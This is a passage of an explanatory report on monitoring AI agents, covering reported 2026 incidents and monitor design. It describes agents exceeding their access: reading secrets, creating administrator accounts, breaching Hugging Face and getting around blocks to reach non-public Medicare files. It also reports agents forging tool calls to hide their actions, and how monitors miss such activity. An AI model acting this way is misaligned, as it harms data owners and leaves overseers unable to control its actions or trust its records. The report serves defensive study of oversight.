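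The new rule for responders may therefore matter more than the new monitor. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. It expects the teams it pages to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and at 16:48 an agent created an administrator account. Responders removed such accounts in the first hours of 20 July. Under the new rule, the tests should have stopped by about 13:03. But the rule also stops work for every false alarm that staff can't resolve in half an hour, so it is practical only if such alarms are rare.

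### The records that investigators had

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of the attack. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They concluded that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had used the message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

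They had two main sets of records:

- **The message board:** about 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files.
- **The agents' transcripts:** about 1,300 records of single runs, with actions and written reasoning.

From a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators estimated that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, often because the agent's environment had been reset. The transcripts also had only approximate start and end times, with no timestamps for individual actions. To put events from different agents in order, the investigators had to reconstruct those timestamps, and they checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls.

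Unreliable records were a bigger problem. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained false tool calls, which agents had created while testing ways to hide their actions. All the cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

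OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the system that stored them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the entries in any important way but can't rule it out. Regular copies on a separate system would have shown whether they did.

There was too much text for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol once missed a large amount of data, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR is therefore less confident in its findings than it would be if people had been able to read all the transcripts.

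### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected an intrusion by AI agents with methods much like those described in this report. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted signals from the company's security telemetry, and the correlation between them exposed the attack. This is one of the few public cases in which event correlation caught a real attack of this kind.

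Hugging Face's monitoring did not catch the attack early. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's account that the agents had been inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. They had already taken credentials and internal data. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action came on 13 July, after the security team cut network access. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

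Hugging Face also used language models to investigate the attack, and says these analysis agents did in hours what usually takes days. A person reading the more than 17,000 recorded events at ten seconds each would need about 47 hours. Commercial models refused to process the attack records because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A monitoring team should test for such refusals before an incident.

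### The Medicare access that nobody noticed for weeks

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained access to non-public files on a statistics site for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agency called Services Australia runs the site. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent read patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents released to the Australian parliament in November.

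| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to an email to Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the moment staff read it | About 36 hours |
| From then until the agency took the site offline | About 4 days |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, which adds a day to the first two stages. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay after the discovery to "validating and investigating the facts".

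OpenAI discovered the access by searching old records in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Keeping those records made the discovery possible but did not provide early warning. If OpenAI had deleted the content of its records after 30 days, as the invoice company considered doing, the evidence might have been gone by August.

The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, and it met repeated blocks on the Medicare site before it got around them. A live monitor could have detected this pattern from a log of refusals. But research agents probably meet blocked pages often, so the monitor would also need to check whether the agent kept trying to get past a block or went elsewhere.

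### Whether security teams can define normal behaviour

Both incidents happened at a company with unusual expertise in AI. The Abnormal AI survey described earlier, published in November 2026, suggests that many other organisations are still working out what to monitor. IT Brew reports that 43.6% of respondents had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents, yet 87% said they had baselining in general mostly or fully in operation. If both figures cover everyone surveyed, at least 30% of respondents gave both answers. They may have better baselines for employees' logins than for agents.

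Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, blames the lack of agent inventories at many companies, which deployed agents before they had rules for them. A company can't build a baseline for an agent it doesn't know about. She recommends that companies list all their agents and give each one an owner who defines its normal behaviour. This advice is sensible even for a company that doesn't buy a monitoring product.

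Help Net Security reports that 43% of respondents chose AI agents when asked where they would invest most in behavioural monitoring over the next two years. Less than a third as many chose the next most common answer. Abnormal AI benefits if companies think they need more of its software, so the survey is better evidence of what buyers worry about than of how well they detect attacks. Still, some of the answers are unfavourable to a vendor, since respondents named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal behaviour as the main obstacles to wider use.

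### Is monitoring at scale ready?

Srikumar and Nguyen argued in July 2026 that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring as many agents as companies now deploy. The main obstacles they see are the cost of keeping records, the computing needed to analyse them in real time, and the shortage of people to review the results. They add that the risk is growing, because the share of agents' tools that can take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

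Vendors are more optimistic. Besides Google's layered service, which was still in preview, companies can buy products that record agents' activity and act on it. Akto says its product logs each violation with the agent and data involved, and can block flagged activity. Elastic, whose software collects and searches security logs, says its existing rules watch for the types of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack. Elastic made this comparison after the attack became public, and it shows only that suitable rules exist. A busy team might still have missed the relevant alerts among all the others.

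The live results support Srikumar and Nguyen's objection about speed more than their objection about volume. A large company can process the volume, since Salesforce screens 1.8 million prompts a day and OpenAI has a language model read tens of millions of sessions. OpenAI runs its own models, though, so the same approach might be too expensive for another company. Salesforce's alerts take at least 12 hours and OpenAI's take up to 30 minutes, while an agent can leak a file in seconds. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

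Reviewers are also in short supply. If each of Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions took four hours to investigate and resolve, one person would need more than a year to get through them all. No single vendor's product solves the problem of records held by different companies. OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare credentials by hand, and a common trace format, which Srikumar and Nguyen also call for, is still under development.

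Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restricting agents can't replace monitoring them, since restrictions work only against failures that someone has predicted. The Hugging Face attack supports their argument, because the agents escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about. But OpenAI found in preliminary tests that its standard instructions and software for customers' agents could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely, a larger improvement than most detectors can offer.

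Restrictions that work this well also make monitoring harder. If the invoice agent had 5 bad sessions in a million instead of 5 in 10,000, the detector's precision would fall from 0.65% to about 0.0065%, or one real alert in roughly 15,000. A company with strong restrictions would do better to monitor attempts to get around them than to look for unusual behaviour in general.
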